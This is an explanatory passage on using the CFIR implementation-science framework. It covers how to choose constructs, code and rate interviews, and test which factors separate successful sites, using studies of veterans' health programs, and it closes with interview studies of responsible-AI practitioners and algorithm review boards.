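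The team then chooses its constructs. Reardon and colleagues advise against asking about all of them, because the interview would be too long and some constructs would be irrelevant. A construct is worth asking about if it is likely to help or hinder the innovation, or if it probably differs enough between sites. Earlier studies, or informal talks with people who know the hospital, can help the team choose.

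### Whom to interview and what to ask

Researchers sample in two stages because CFIR describes organizations but the people interviewed are individuals. They first pick the inner settings, perhaps a mix of rich and poor hospitals or urban and rural ones. Within each, they look for people with influence or power over implementation, usually the key decision-makers and those who deliver the innovation. They try to vary role, profession and time in the job, and they can ask each person whom else to interview. These referrals find people whom an organization chart would miss, but probably not those who quit in frustration.

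An interviewer might ask a head nurse why the hospital is introducing scanners at all. This question isn't tied to any particular construct. Reardon and colleagues insist on including some questions like this because the team chose its constructs by guessing what would matter. *Development and application of a qualitative rapid analysis framework* describes the same precaution in a set of 92 interviews about introducing the cholesterol drug inclisiran in primary care. The researchers added questions from outside CFIR and left space in their summaries for unexpected topics.

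A survey costs less than interviews and can reach more people. But its questions are based on assumptions the researchers made in advance, whereas an interviewer can follow up on unexpected answers. Reardon and colleagues also warn that few researchers have validated CFIR questionnaires.

### From a transcript to a rating

In an in-depth analysis, at least two analysts read the transcripts and label each relevant passage with a code. Most codes are CFIR constructs, and the analysts add others for anything the framework does not cover. They work separately, then meet to settle their differences. If money is short, they can code about a tenth of the transcripts together until they agree, then divide the rest.

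Suppose the head nurse of a ward where scanning has stalled says the following (the passage is invented):

> The training in March was fine. Then the new wing opened and they took two of my nurses, so nobody had time to scan on the ten o'clock round. The director kept saying scanning mattered to him. When I asked for cover, he told me to wait until the summer. And we already have a second nurse checking every dose, so I'm not sure what the scanner adds.

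Two analysts, Ruth and Omar, code it like this:

| Remark | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| The training was fine | Access to Knowledge & Information | Access to Knowledge & Information |
| The new wing took two nurses | Work Infrastructure | Relative Priority |
| The director praised scanning but refused cover | Motivation (High-level Leaders) | Relative Priority |
| A second nurse already checks every dose | Innovation Relative Advantage | Innovation Relative Advantage |

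Ruth has a good case for coding the missing nurses as Work Infrastructure, which includes staffing levels. Omar focuses on the cause of the shortage, which is that management cared more about the new wing. Using Ruth's code in the final report will lead the hospital to try to hire nurses, while using Omar's will lead somebody to ask the director to give scanning a higher priority. The analysts could also apply both codes and record that low priority caused the shortage, which Reardon and colleagues call causation coding. Anyone who later counts barriers should remember that these two came from one decision.

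The director is harder to code. He may care a great deal about scanning but have no nurses to spare, and the head nurse can't know whether that is the case. The analysts need to interview him, though he may well describe himself too favorably.

Ruth and Omar agree on the code for the last remark, but doubts about the scanner may not be why the nurses didn't use it. The head nurse may have thought of those doubts only once there was no time to scan. Interviews collect the reasons people give, and agreement on how to code a reason doesn't show that it was the cause.

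After coding, the analysts collect each site's material under each construct, summarize it and rate the construct. The rating combines a direction (helped or hindered) with a strength, from -2 to +2. *Rapid versus traditional qualitative analysis using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research* (Nevedal, Reardon and colleagues, 2021) also uses 0 for neutral, X for mixed and M for missing. Omar might give Relative Priority a -2 because the new wing stopped scanning on a whole round. Ruth might prefer -1 if a pharmacist has told her that the night shift went on scanning. They discuss it, agree on a rating and write down why.

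Analysts rate a site by judging whose account is most informative about the construct, not by averaging the accounts. If the director's account deserves a +2 and those of three nurses each deserve a -2, the mean of -1 matches none of them. Because the rating depends on this judgment, Reardon and colleagues want readers to look at the summary along with the number.

Nevedal and colleagues report ratings from a Veterans Affairs program in which facility leaders competed for six months of help with introducing a new practice. Leadership Engagement, a construct of the 2009 version, got a -2 at a facility where most leaders were temporary or missing and staff had to brief each replacement. It got a +2 at a facility where leaders encouraged staff to take part and added the practice to the pay-for-performance plan.

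The ratings for Available Resources were less clear-cut. One facility got an X because it had money for equipment but its project leader had little time. Another got a +1 because it already had the equipment and its project leaders, who also lacked time at first, were given more later. If the interviews had been held a few months earlier, that facility might well have got an X too.

### How often raters disagree

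A study of the Dutch KLIK portal gives some idea of how far informed people can differ about barriers. Patients use the portal at home to answer questions about their health and well-being, and their doctor discusses the results with them at the next visit. Van Oers, Teela and colleagues (2020), in *A retrospective assessment of the KLIK PROM portal implementation*, asked eight members of the team behind the portal, including all the authors, to mark independently which of the 2009 version's 39 constructs were current barriers. At least five of the eight marked the same 13 constructs.

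Overall agreement was 68.1%. The paper reports 75.9% agreement on barriers and 53.1% on constructs that were not barriers, but it has probably switched these two figures. Combined with the overall figure, they imply that about two-thirds of all the marks were for "barrier", which is inconsistent with a majority marking only 13 of the 39 constructs as barriers. If they are switched, then when one member marked a construct as a barrier, a randomly chosen colleague agreed only about half the time.

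Trained analysts who code the same transcript should agree more than the KLIK team did, because the team made yes-or-no judgments about a whole program in more than 20 centers and each member knew a different part of it. Still, the team marked Complexity as a barrier although 72% of clinicians in an evaluation had found the portal easy to use. Raters differ on whether a problem for a minority counts as a barrier, and the construct's definition does not specify.

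Neighboring constructs can also be hard to tell apart. Kirk and colleagues mention a study of a veterans' weight management program in which coders struggled to separate Design Quality and Packaging from Access to Knowledge and Information. To help, they wrote down examples from their own data, which other coders can now consult online.

### In-depth and rapid analysis

Nevedal and colleagues used in-depth analysis, which is slow, for one group of interviews in the Veterans Affairs program and tried a faster method on a later group. The earlier group had 57 interviews at 17 facilities, and the later group had 72 shorter interviews at 16 facilities, with about 50 hours of recordings in each.

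In the rapid method, one analyst takes notes during the interview and immediately afterwards types them into a spreadsheet with a row for each construct and a column for each facility. A second analyst listens to the recording, which is not transcribed, and corrects the entries.

| Task | In-depth (hours) | Rapid (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Managing data | 34 | 0.5 |
| Interviewing | 50 | 50 |
| Coding interviews | 275 | 196 |
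| Summarizing and rating facilities | 224 | 63 |
| Interpreting results | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 683 | 409.5 |

The rapid method took 40% less time than the in-depth analysis and saved $7,250 in transcription costs. More than half of the saved hours came from summarizing and rating. In the in-depth analysis, the coded passages for each facility filled an average of 108 pages, partly because the same passage often appeared under several constructs, and both analysts had to read it each time. The transcripts also took two to six weeks to arrive. The rapid method let the team give partners preliminary results while the interviews were still going on, which is useful if a hospital plans to launch something next month.

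Even the rapid method took about ten working weeks of one person's time, and the analysts had to set aside about three hours for each interview. It also yields shorter quotations and less detail, and it requires someone who can place a remark under the right construct within an hour or two of hearing it. Members of the CFIR team have also tried a shorter list of constructs, which Domlyn, Dodge and colleagues (2026) evaluate in *Evaluating the utility of an abbreviated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*, using a study of a suicide prevention program.

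The comparison is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about quality. The same two analysts handled both groups, and they acknowledge that some of the saving may come from practice. They judged rigor by whether each method had safeguards such as two analysts per interview and access to the recordings. They did not apply both methods to the same interviews and compare the ratings, so they might not have noticed if a rapid analysis missed something.

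Gale, Wu and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Comparison of rapid vs in-depth qualitative analytic methods from a process evaluation*, which compared the findings of the two methods in one evaluation. According to Nevedal and colleagues, the findings were consistent, and the in-depth analysis took 69 days longer. But Gale and colleagues' rapid method used transcripts, so their result is stronger support for quick summarizing than for working from notes.

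### Interviews before a launch

The e-BP trial tested a program in which patients measured their blood pressure at home and a pharmacist adjusted their treatment through secure online messages. Almost twice as many patients got their blood pressure under control as with usual care. The trial took place in a large medical group with its own pharmacists and an electronic record that patients could see. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Evidence-based Blood Pressure Control in Community Practice*, Robins, Jackson and colleagues (2013) wanted to know how the program would work in smaller practices.

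The researchers interviewed 35 people connected with four practices in Washington and Idaho: eight doctors and other medical providers, nine clinic staff, six pharmacists and 12 patients. They took the interview questions from a different framework, the Chronic Care Model. They added CFIR when they coded the transcripts because they needed categories for what people expected to help or hinder the program.

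Kirk and colleagues present this study as a success for early interviews. They say the interviews revealed that many clinics lacked the in-house pharmacist the program needed, and that the researchers then looked for ways to redesign the program. The finding is less dramatic in the original paper, because Robins and colleagues already knew that small practices rarely have a pharmacist, and two of the four practices did have one who provided some clinical services.

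The interviews were more useful for testing the obvious workaround, which was to have medical assistants and practical nurses do the pharmacist's job. These staff had followed protocols for minor infections before, but they said they already had too much work and felt uneasy about the extra responsibility. Doctors preferred a pharmacist, provided it was someone they knew and trusted. An outside pharmacist would therefore have filled the vacancy, but some doctors would have hesitated to work with them, which a planner with only a staff list would probably not foresee.

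Money also came up repeatedly. Insurers did not pay for much of the work, and one provider expected to have to justify spending $60,000 or more across five clinics once the grant ended. A retail pharmacist who filled up to 535 prescriptions a day could not see how to find the time. Only one practice had a website where patients could exchange secure messages with the clinic.

*Factors influencing implementation of a self-measured blood pressure program*, a later assessment of six community health centers in Texas, also lists staffing among the barriers, but it identifies the use of team members other than doctors as a facilitator. The reluctance that Robins and colleagues found among clinic staff may therefore be specific to the four practices they studied, and they warn that their results may not generalize.

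All these findings are forecasts, so people who say that a program would be too much work may manage it well, and enthusiasts may soon give up. The sample was also favorable, because the researchers approached practices that local network leaders thought would be willing and whose own leaders had expressed interest. The study therefore provides no information about practices that weren't interested in the program. Those practices may have had different concerns from the ones interviewed, or the same concerns, in which case these concerns can't explain why only some practices were interested.

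### Interviews after a launch

Ethos, an Australian program against unprofessional behavior among hospital staff, is an example of an innovation that researchers studied after it was in place. Staff use an online form to report a colleague's good or bad behavior, anonymously if they wish. A trained team sorts the reports, and a peer or manager then talks to the colleague. Eight hospitals in one group introduced the program between 2017 and 2020.

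Churruca, Westbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective analysis of factors influencing the implementation of a program*, used interviews with 15 executives and 30 middle managers, written comments from 1,636 people in a survey of hospital staff, answers from 60 of the peers who delivered messages, and two internal documents. One researcher coded all of it with the 2009 version of the framework, and another reviewed the coding. They classified each construct as a barrier, an enabler or mixed, and counted only the constructs that appeared often enough.

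They found seven barriers, four enablers and three mixed factors. Most staff agreed that bad behavior was a problem, so Tension for Change was an enabler. But many distrusted the program and doubted that leaders who had tolerated bullying for years would act on it. Relative Priority was mixed because the peers believed in Ethos, while middle managers saw staff who were too busy with patients to care about the training.

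The program's handling of confidentiality contributed to barriers under several constructs. The form asked for so much detail that some staff feared the person they reported would recognize them, which the researchers coded as Design Quality and Packaging. Confidentiality also meant that nobody told senders what had happened to their messages, and hospitals published little about how people used the program. The researchers coded this under Goals and Feedback. The seven barriers are therefore not independent, and a hospital that redesigned the form and its privacy rules might reduce more than one of them.

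The study also shows why a barrier's name is a poor guide to the remedy. Churruca and colleagues used a tool that matches constructs from the 2009 version with strategies that experts recommend. It produced 35 recommendations, 14 of which the Ethos team had already used without the tool's help. Only four of those 14 fully addressed the barrier. For example, the Ethos team set up regular exchanges between hospitals, a recommended response to poor communication, but these did not address the poor communication between doctors, nurses and managers within each hospital.

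The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their data, which were not collected to study implementation. The staff survey asked about unprofessional behavior, which probably drew more complaints than praise. A construct that rarely appears in the data may still have mattered, since nobody asked about it. The later interviews took place during the pandemic, which may explain some of the program's fall in priority.

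The study can't show which barrier hindered implementation most. The researchers classified each construct for the group as a whole and did not compare the barriers at each hospital with a measure of how well it had implemented Ethos. If distrust of leaders and fear of exposure were both common everywhere, more interviews at the same hospitals would not separate their effects. How often people mention a barrier doesn't reveal much about its effect either, because they may talk most about what annoys them. The study also didn't include a hospital that had turned the program down. Staff at such a hospital might have been equally distrustful, or its director might have had no budget.

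### A study with the revised constructs

*Implementation of clinical hypertension guidelines and single pill combinations* applies the 2022 version of the framework to Australian family doctors' use of high blood pressure guidelines and of tablets that combine several drugs. The complexity of treatment and of using the combined tablets was a barrier, while having fewer pills for patients to take was a facilitator.

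The study lists patients' missed appointments and lack of awareness of the risks as barriers in the Outer Setting. Because the framework's revision moved patients to the Individuals domain, another team could reasonably have listed both barriers there. A reader who compares two studies by counting barriers in each domain could easily mistake this difference in classification for a difference between clinics.

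Researchers could miss one Inner Setting barrier if they relied on interviews alone. Many practices did not audit their records, so doctors overestimated how many patients had their blood pressure under control. Researchers would need the patient records to discover the mistake.

### How researchers used the 2009 version

Kirk and colleagues searched for articles from August 2009 to January 2015 that cited the original CFIR paper and found 429. They excluded 356 that did not really use the framework, for instance because they mentioned it only as background, and 47 that were reviews, study plans or similar. The remaining 26 articles, or 6%, used CFIR in a meaningful way.

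The figures for the 26 articles are more worrying than the 6%. Researchers often cite a well-known paper in an introduction and have no reason to do more, but those who wrote the 26 articles had chosen to work with CFIR.

| What the researchers did | Articles out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Explained why they chose their constructs | 3 |
| Used CFIR only to analyze data | 14 |
| Used CFIR for both data collection and analysis | 6 |
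| Reported only domains, with no constructs | 9 |
| Examined any outcome | 11 |
| Tested whether constructs were associated with outcomes | 6 |

(The 14 comes from the review's text. Its breakdown by study design adds up to 12.)

Some researchers who used CFIR only for analysis regretted it, because they discovered too late that they had not asked about something important. Others used its constructs as a checklist when they wrote their interview questions, and said that they would otherwise have missed relevant factors or asked about irrelevant ones.

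Damschroder co-authored the review, so its criticisms don't come from opponents of the CFIR. Kirk and colleagues partly excuse the results by pointing out that studies take years to plan, fund and publish. They also note that a review of another framework, PARIHS, found similar weaknesses about ten years after PARIHS was published.

Two later studies share some of these habits. van Oers and colleagues and Churruca and colleagues both applied the framework retrospectively, and neither tested whether its constructs were associated with a measured outcome. Two studies can't establish a trend, and Churruca and colleagues clearly explained the limits of their approach. But anyone who tried to combine studies like these would face the same problem as Kirk and colleagues, who wanted to find out which constructs affected outcomes, and under what conditions, but found that too few articles specified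 which constructs they had used.

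## Studies that compare sites and link constructs to results

The Veterans Affairs health system's Telephone Lifestyle Coaching program offered patients up to nine calls with a coach about diet, exercise, smoking and similar habits. Researchers had enough information to rate Relative Priority at nine facilities, and they rated eight of them negative. The facilities with the second-lowest and second-highest rates of referral to the program both got a -2. Interviewers at either facility could fairly have reported low priority as a barrier, but that shared barrier can't explain why one referred more than five times as many patients per 1,000 as the other.

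A facilitator present at every site also can't explain why results differ between sites. In *Coincidence analysis*, Whitaker, Sperber and colleagues (2020) examined why some Swedish counties vaccinated more girls than others. They could exclude the availability of the vaccine at primary care centers as an explanation, because all 21 counties offered it there.

A barrier that all the sites share may still do a lot of harm. If every facility had given the coaching program a higher priority, they might all have referred twice as many patients. Comparing sites can't detect this, because it only provides information about factors that vary among them.

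Pooling many studies doesn't show which barriers affect results if the studies only report which barriers came up. Lobczowska, Banik and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-review of implementation determinants for policies promoting healthy diet*, reviewed 25 reviews and 17 policy documents, and cost was one of seven determinants that at least two-thirds of them supported. So cost is worth asking about, but this finding doesn't show that cost distinguishes successful policies from failed ones. The researchers call for studies that test the association between determinants and implementation success.

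A **difference-maker** is a construct whose ratings separate the successful sites from the unsuccessful ones. To look for one, researchers arrange the ratings in a matrix of constructs by sites and sort the sites by implementation outcome. Reardon and colleagues suggest reading the matrix by eye if there are few sites. With more sites, researchers can calculate correlations or search for combinations of constructs.

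### Five sites compared by eye

Damschroder and Lowery (2013), in *Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program*, studied MOVE!, a program that Veterans Affairs introduced nationally. They interviewed 24 staff at five facilities 18 to 22 months after the launch. Their main outcome measure was the number of participants per 1,000 eligible veterans. In the program's second year, the two successful facilities had 19 and 38, and the two unsuccessful ones had 3 and 12. The fifth had almost none in the first year and 7 in the second, after a fresh start, so the researchers classified it as in transition.

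One of the unsuccessful facilities had looked like a success in the first year, with 27 participants per 1,000. The researchers then learned that these participants had received only an initial assessment before the facility sent them to a community program. If the researchers had relied on the count alone, they would have counted it as a successful site when comparing facilities on every construct.

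| Construct (2009 version) | Low | Low | In transition | High | High | Difference-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Advantage | -2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | Strong |
| Networks and Communications | -2 | -2 | +1 | +2 | +2 | Strong |
| Relative Priority | -1 | -2 | -2 | +1 | +2 | Strong |
| Available Resources | -2 | -2 | -1 | +1 | -1 | Weak |
| Appointed implementation leaders | -1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | No |
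| Adaptability | -2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | No |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Of the 31 constructs assessed, ten strongly separated the two high facilities from the two low ones, and two did so weakly. Sixteen showed no clear pattern, and the rest had too little data or did not apply. (The abstract lists Executing among the ten, but the matrix has Planning there and marks Executing as not applicable.)

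The two low facilities seem to have failed for partly different reasons. Staff at the first preferred the community program, which offered walking and swimming classes, so the facility was rated -2 for Relative Advantage. Staff at the second had a mildly favorable view of MOVE!, but they were busy with a backlog of patients and with veterans returning from Iraq. Communication was poor at both facilities, and some patients at the first arrived for MOVE! expecting to see a movie.

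Twelve difference-makers is a suspiciously high number for a study of four facilities. There are six ways to choose which two of four facilities get the two highest ratings, so a construct unrelated to success would favor the two successful ones about one time in six (less often if ratings tie). Among the 28 constructs with a usable pattern, chance alone could produce four or five difference-makers. The study found more than that, but the ratings also depend on one another. The first low facility got a -2 on 11 constructs. When one site does badly on nearly everything, many constructs will look like difference-makers even if only a few of them affected the result.

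Damschroder and Lowery acknowledge that five sites were too few to study how constructs combine. They also warn against dismissing constructs that did not vary. Four of the five facilities had enthusiastic, capable coordinators, whom the researchers thought essential to any success.

### Eleven sites and a correlation

*Implementation evaluation of the Telephone Lifestyle Coaching (TLC) program* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2017) covered more sites. The researchers selected 12 of the program's 24 facilities to cover a range of sizes and levels of readiness, and interviewed 102 people in two rounds. The published matrix has 11 facilities. An outside company did the coaching, so the facilities' main job was to refer patients, and the researchers used the referral rate as their outcome. Over the first 12 months, the rate ranged from 2.0 to 14.5 per 1,000 primary care patients.

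They then correlated each construct's ratings with the referral rates. A correlation, r, runs from -1 to +1. Its p-value is the probability of getting one at least that strong, in either direction, if the ratings and the referrals were unrelated. Four constructs had p-values below 0.05:

| Construct | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Structural Characteristics | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Engaging key staff, such as primary care doctors | 0.66 | 0.03 |
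| Capable implementation leaders | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Planning | -0.68 | 0.04 |

The figures for implementation leaders are consistent with a sample of 11 sites. The test statistic is t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and n is the number of sites. For r = 0.65 and n = 11, t is about 2.57, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.03. With so few sites, the estimate is very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

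Most of this correlation comes from two facilities that scored -2 for their leaders and had very few referrals. The other nine scored +1 or +2, and among them the correlation is only about 0.33. The same two facilities also had the only negative ratings for engaging key staff, so the two correlations partly reflect the same observation.

A capable leader was not enough to ensure a high referral rate, either. One facility got a +2 for its leaders but had the second-lowest referral rate. Only doctors there could make referrals, and a coordinator said they were rebelling against any extra work.

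The correlation for Structural Characteristics depends heavily on the facility with the most referrals, the only one with a positive rating. Without it, r falls to 0.59 and p rises to about 0.07. One facility near the top in referrals put all its prevention programs under one of the coaching program's leaders, so a doctor could refer a patient to the whole set without choosing among them.

Poor plans at two facilities with few referrals help explain the negative correlation for Planning. Both facilities had planned to start with remote community clinics, whose patients lived far from the on-site programs. Some of these clinics were hundreds of miles from the project leaders, who underestimated how much work it would take to win over the staff. The two facilities with the most referrals had no rating for Planning.

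#### How many of these results could be chance?

If none of the 39 constructs in the 2009 version were related to success, testing them all at the 5% level would still produce about two false positives on average (39 × 0.05 = 1.95). The coaching matrix has 22 correlations, so the expected number of false positives is 1.1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%.

Four of the 22 tests passed the 0.05 threshold. If the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more passes only about 2% of the time, so it is unlikely that all four are flukes. But they are not independent, so a cluster of false positives is more likely than that figure suggests. No single result is secure either, because the smallest p-value in the study is 0.01. The Bonferroni correction, a strict way to allow for many tests, divides 0.05 by 22 and requires a p-value below about 0.002.

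The researchers also classed a construct as a weak difference-maker if its r was at least 0.50 and its p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. According to Reardon and colleagues, the team set its cut-offs in advance. Compatibility met the rule (r = 0.55, p = 0.08). Networks and Communications (r = 0.58) and Organizational Incentives and Rewards (r = 0.98) did not, because both had p-values of about 0.13, but the researchers still counted them as weak difference-makers. The 0.98 is based on three facilities, because nobody at the others mentioned incentives.

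The number of constructs matters because other researchers use it. *Choosing implementation strategies to address contextual barriers* reports that seven constructs were associated with outcomes in the coaching study, and uses them to illustrate how a team might choose strategies. Only five constructs met the stated rule, and one of those, Planning, had a negative association.

### Coincidence analysis

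Correlations can miss a factor that matters only in certain circumstances. A short circuit, for example, burns a house down only if there is something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler, and lightning can start a fire without a short circuit. Coincidence analysis looks for causes of this kind by searching for combinations of factors that are enough to produce a result, and for alternative routes to the same result. It has appeared in over 50 articles in health services research and implementation science since 2020, according to *Difference-Makers for Robust Implementation of a Nursing Home Advance Care Planning*.

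*Engaging Operational Partners Is Critical for Successful Implementation of Research Products* (Dodge, Youles and colleagues, 2023) applied the framework to 32 Veterans Affairs research projects on access to care, comparing projects rather than sites. In a survey, project leaders reported whether anyone had put their product, such as a new tool, into use. Eleven said fully, 12 partly and nine not at all. The abstract's percentages do not match these counts. The survey covered 14 possible barriers and facilitators, and the full analysis included nine of them.

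Two came out as difference-makers: contact with national leaders of the health system, and commitment from leaders at the local site. Either was enough. The model amounts to this truth table:

| Contact with national leaders | Commitment from local leaders | Product in use, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The algorithm starts with single factors. National contact is sufficient, because every row that has it ends in use, but it is not necessary, because the third row ends in use without it. Local commitment is also sufficient but not necessary. Every row that ends in use has national contact or local commitment.

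The table also shows that adding national contact turns failure into success for projects without local commitment (compare the last row with the second) but makes no difference for projects that already have local commitment. A correlation would average over these two situations and understate how much national contact matters for projects without local commitment.

Real data rarely fit a model perfectly, so researchers report two measures of fit. *Consistency* is the share of cases matching the model that also had the outcome, here 100%. *Coverage* is the share of cases with the outcome that the model accounts for, here 91%, which would be 21 of the 23 projects with at least partial use.

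Those figures are hard to reconcile with the survey results. Twenty-one project leaders said they had contacted a national office or shared their product with one. If all 21 succeeded, as 100% consistency requires, national contact alone would account for 21 of the 23 successes, and local commitment would explain no others. The analysis may have used fewer projects, since only 24 leaders answered the question about local commitment, or it may have coded contact differently.

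Among those who answered, 70% said they had enough resources, 62% had enough IT support and 61% had a local champion, but none of these was a difference-maker. National leaders' support and commitment, which the survey measured separately from contact, wasn't one either. Dodge and colleagues warn that these null results don't make the other factors irrelevant, because 32 projects cover only a few of the possible combinations.

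Such an analysis can easily overfit. In the Swedish vaccination data, Whitaker and colleagues had 12 usable factors, which can combine in 6,144 ways, but only 21 counties, so they kept five factors and merged some of them. Their main result was that uptake was high if a county offered the vaccine in all schools, or in some schools with media coverage. An earlier regression had found that only the schools mattered.

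Seven of the eight counties that matched this model had high uptake. The researchers needed another factor to explain the eighth, and five different models fit the data perfectly, so the fit gave no reason to prefer one of them. They chose the one in which cinema or YouTube advertising backfired because it seemed the most plausible. They disclose this and warn that insisting on a perfect fit can produce false positives.

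### Does a list of factors explain anything?

Lobczowska and colleagues criticize CFIR for listing determinants without explaining how they operate, such as the stage at which each one matters. *Letter to the editor on "the implementation research logic model"* (Sales, Barnaby and Rentes, 2021) makes a similar criticism of implementation frameworks in general. A team that doesn't know what causes a barrier has to guess at a remedy, perhaps by brainstorming.

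In the coaching study, doctors at several facilities were frustrated that they never heard what had happened to the patients they referred. The coaches had no direct access to those facilities' electronic records, so their notes were hard for the doctors to find, and some doctors saw little point in referring anyone else. The researchers recorded this under Compatibility. A manager who read only that the program had low Compatibility, and not the interviews that explained why, might have redesigned the referral form instead of giving the doctors the reports they wanted on their patients.

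CFIR's defenders can reply that this was a task for the interviews. The framework is only a starting point for theories, and analysts can code the links between constructs as well as the constructs. Coincidence analysis can also find causal chains. Sullivan, Miech and colleagues (2025) used it in *Explaining site-level fidelity within a national initiative* to study how closely 18 Veterans Affairs medical centers followed a guidebook on reporting and investigating patient safety events. They concluded that good Networks and Communications was a precondition for high Leadership Engagement, which was associated with closer adherence.

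This is a reasonable defense of the list, but it is also an admission that the list alone explains little. The direction of a causal chain is also hard to establish from ratings that summarize a whole period. At one MOVE! facility, staff first held classes in a room full of stored equipment, and got a permanent room only after they showed that patients would come. At another, the coordinator raised the program's priority by linking it to a new bariatric surgery program. Resources and priority can therefore be results of progress as well as causes of it, and a +2 rating does not show which they were.

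### Ratings colored by the result

Hindsight can affect the ratings through both the interviewees and the analysts. The four Veterans Affairs studies differ a good deal in how well they guard against it.

| Study | Source of the outcome | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MOVE! | Participation records and a check of what each site offered | Analysts; the methods section mentions no blinding |
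| Telephone coaching | Referral records | Analysts who did not know the referral rates |
| Access projects | Project leaders' survey answers | The same survey answers |
| Safety guidebook | Two analysts, from interviews | The same two analysts, from the same interviews |

The coaching study has the best protection against analysts adjusting a leader's score to fit the results, because they learned the referral rates only after they had finished rating. But the people they interviewed knew roughly how things were going, and an analyst could guess the result from what they said. For example, a project lead at the facility with the fewest referrals told them that "in hindsight I realized that I went into this kind of naively".

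The access study is more exposed to biased answers, because a project leader whose tool nobody used may remember local managers as less committed than they were. Dodge and colleagues argue that their result makes sense because leaders control budgets and staff. Leaders do control both, but this explanation would be just as plausible if the answers were biased.

The guidebook study found that Networks and Communications was both necessary and sufficient for following the guidebook closely. But a center's score for following the guidebook included notifying the right people of serious events, involving leaders in reviews and sharing lessons across the organization, so a center with good communication would score well on these items almost by definition. The result may still be right, but an outcome taken from records, such as the number of events reported, would test it better.

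### Can the ratings predict success?

To test prediction properly, researchers would rate sites before launch, set the ratings aside and compare them with results a year later. None of these four studies did this. The first interviews in the coaching study took place two to four months after launch, and the final ratings also drew on a second round of interviews four to five months later.

The two studies led by Damschroder allow a rougher test. If the 12 constructs that separated facilities in the MOVE! study do so more generally, they should also separate facilities in the coaching program, which the same health system introduced a few years later. The coaching matrix includes 11 of the 12.

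| Difference-maker for MOVE! | r in the coaching study | p |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and Communications | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Relative Priority | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Reflecting and Evaluating | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Leadership Engagement | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Patient Needs and Resources | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Relative Advantage | -0.09 | 0.80 |
| Goals and Feedback | -0.11 | 0.75 |
| Available Resources | -0.17 | 0.67 |
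| Tension for Change | -0.24 | 0.54 |
| External Policy and Incentives | -0.28 | 0.65 |
| Planning | -0.68 | 0.04 |

These predictions mostly failed. Six of the 11 correlations are negative, and the only one significant at the 5% level, for Planning, has the wrong sign. With only 11 facilities, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, so moderate effects can't be ruled out. Leadership Engagement or Relative Priority may have mattered even though their correlations were not significant. That is harder to say of Relative Advantage, which was positive at all 11 facilities and so did little to distinguish them.

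Damschroder and colleagues suggest that the programs were too different, since local staff ran MOVE! in person while an outside company did the coaching by phone. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a hospital about to introduce a third program can't assume the difference-makers from either study will apply.

Networks and Communications has the best record. It separated the MOVE! facilities, came fairly close in the coaching study, and was the main finding for the guidebook. But all three studies took place in the same health system, and the last two results have the weaknesses described above.

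An experiment would be more convincing than another comparison. Researchers could help some randomly chosen facilities improve communication between program staff and primary care doctors, and see whether referrals rose there. The national office behind MOVE! did adopt some of Damschroder and Lowery's recommendations, but when their paper appeared, nobody had systematically evaluated whether the changes had helped.

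## What interviews with AI practitioners found

Since about 2019, researchers have been asking people in AI companies why an organization uses, or fails to use, practices it says it supports. CFIR is used to study a similar question. Most of these practices are called **responsible AI**, an industry term for efforts to make AI systems fair, private, explainable and safe. A typical example is a fairness test, which checks whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. None of the interview studies described here used CFIR, and none was designed to sample frontier labs.

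### Volunteers and review boards

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 people from 19 organizations, conducted in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. They most often described their organizations as acting only under outside pressure, above all bad press. Some had learned to use this, for instance by asking in meetings what would happen if the news organization ProPublica found out about a problem.

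Most interviewees also said that no available metric captured the value of their work. Companies usually judged them on work that brought in revenue, and volunteers had trouble fitting their efforts into performance reviews. An engineer who spends a month removing a bias from a model may therefore have less to report at review time than a colleague who shipped a feature. Often no one was clearly responsible for the work, which helps explain why so much of it fell to volunteers.

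By 2023, some organizations had a more formal arrangement. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people between July and September of that year. Eight reported an **algorithm review board**, an internal committee that reviews algorithms during development or before release. (None of the boards actually had that name.)

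| Interviewees' sector | Interviewees | With a review board | Board can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tech | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Nonprofit or academic | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All six interviewees from health and finance had a board, compared with two of the other 11. If the eight boards were spread at random across the 17 interviewees, all six would have one only about 0.2% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the sectors were grouped this way after the pattern was seen. Still, the pattern fits what the interviewees said about conditions for success. Ten of the 17 named integration with existing oversight, more than named anything else. A bank that already checks every credit model can add AI models to that process, while a software company may have to create one. Leadership support, receptive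 developers and an existing regulatory culture got six mentions each.

Money was the most common challenge, with 13 mentions. Seven interviewees said people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. Review times varied widely. At one finance company, a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. At one health organization, the full process could take more than a year.

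Thirteen interviewees reported written policies and only eight reported review boards, yet Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards were the most widely used approach they found. They also conclude that boards were the most effective, but this rests on interviewees' opinions. Nobody could give a threshold for a successful board, and one finance interviewee measured success by the absence of public failures. A board could do well on that measure through luck, or because its company built nothing risky.

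### What changed, and what didn't

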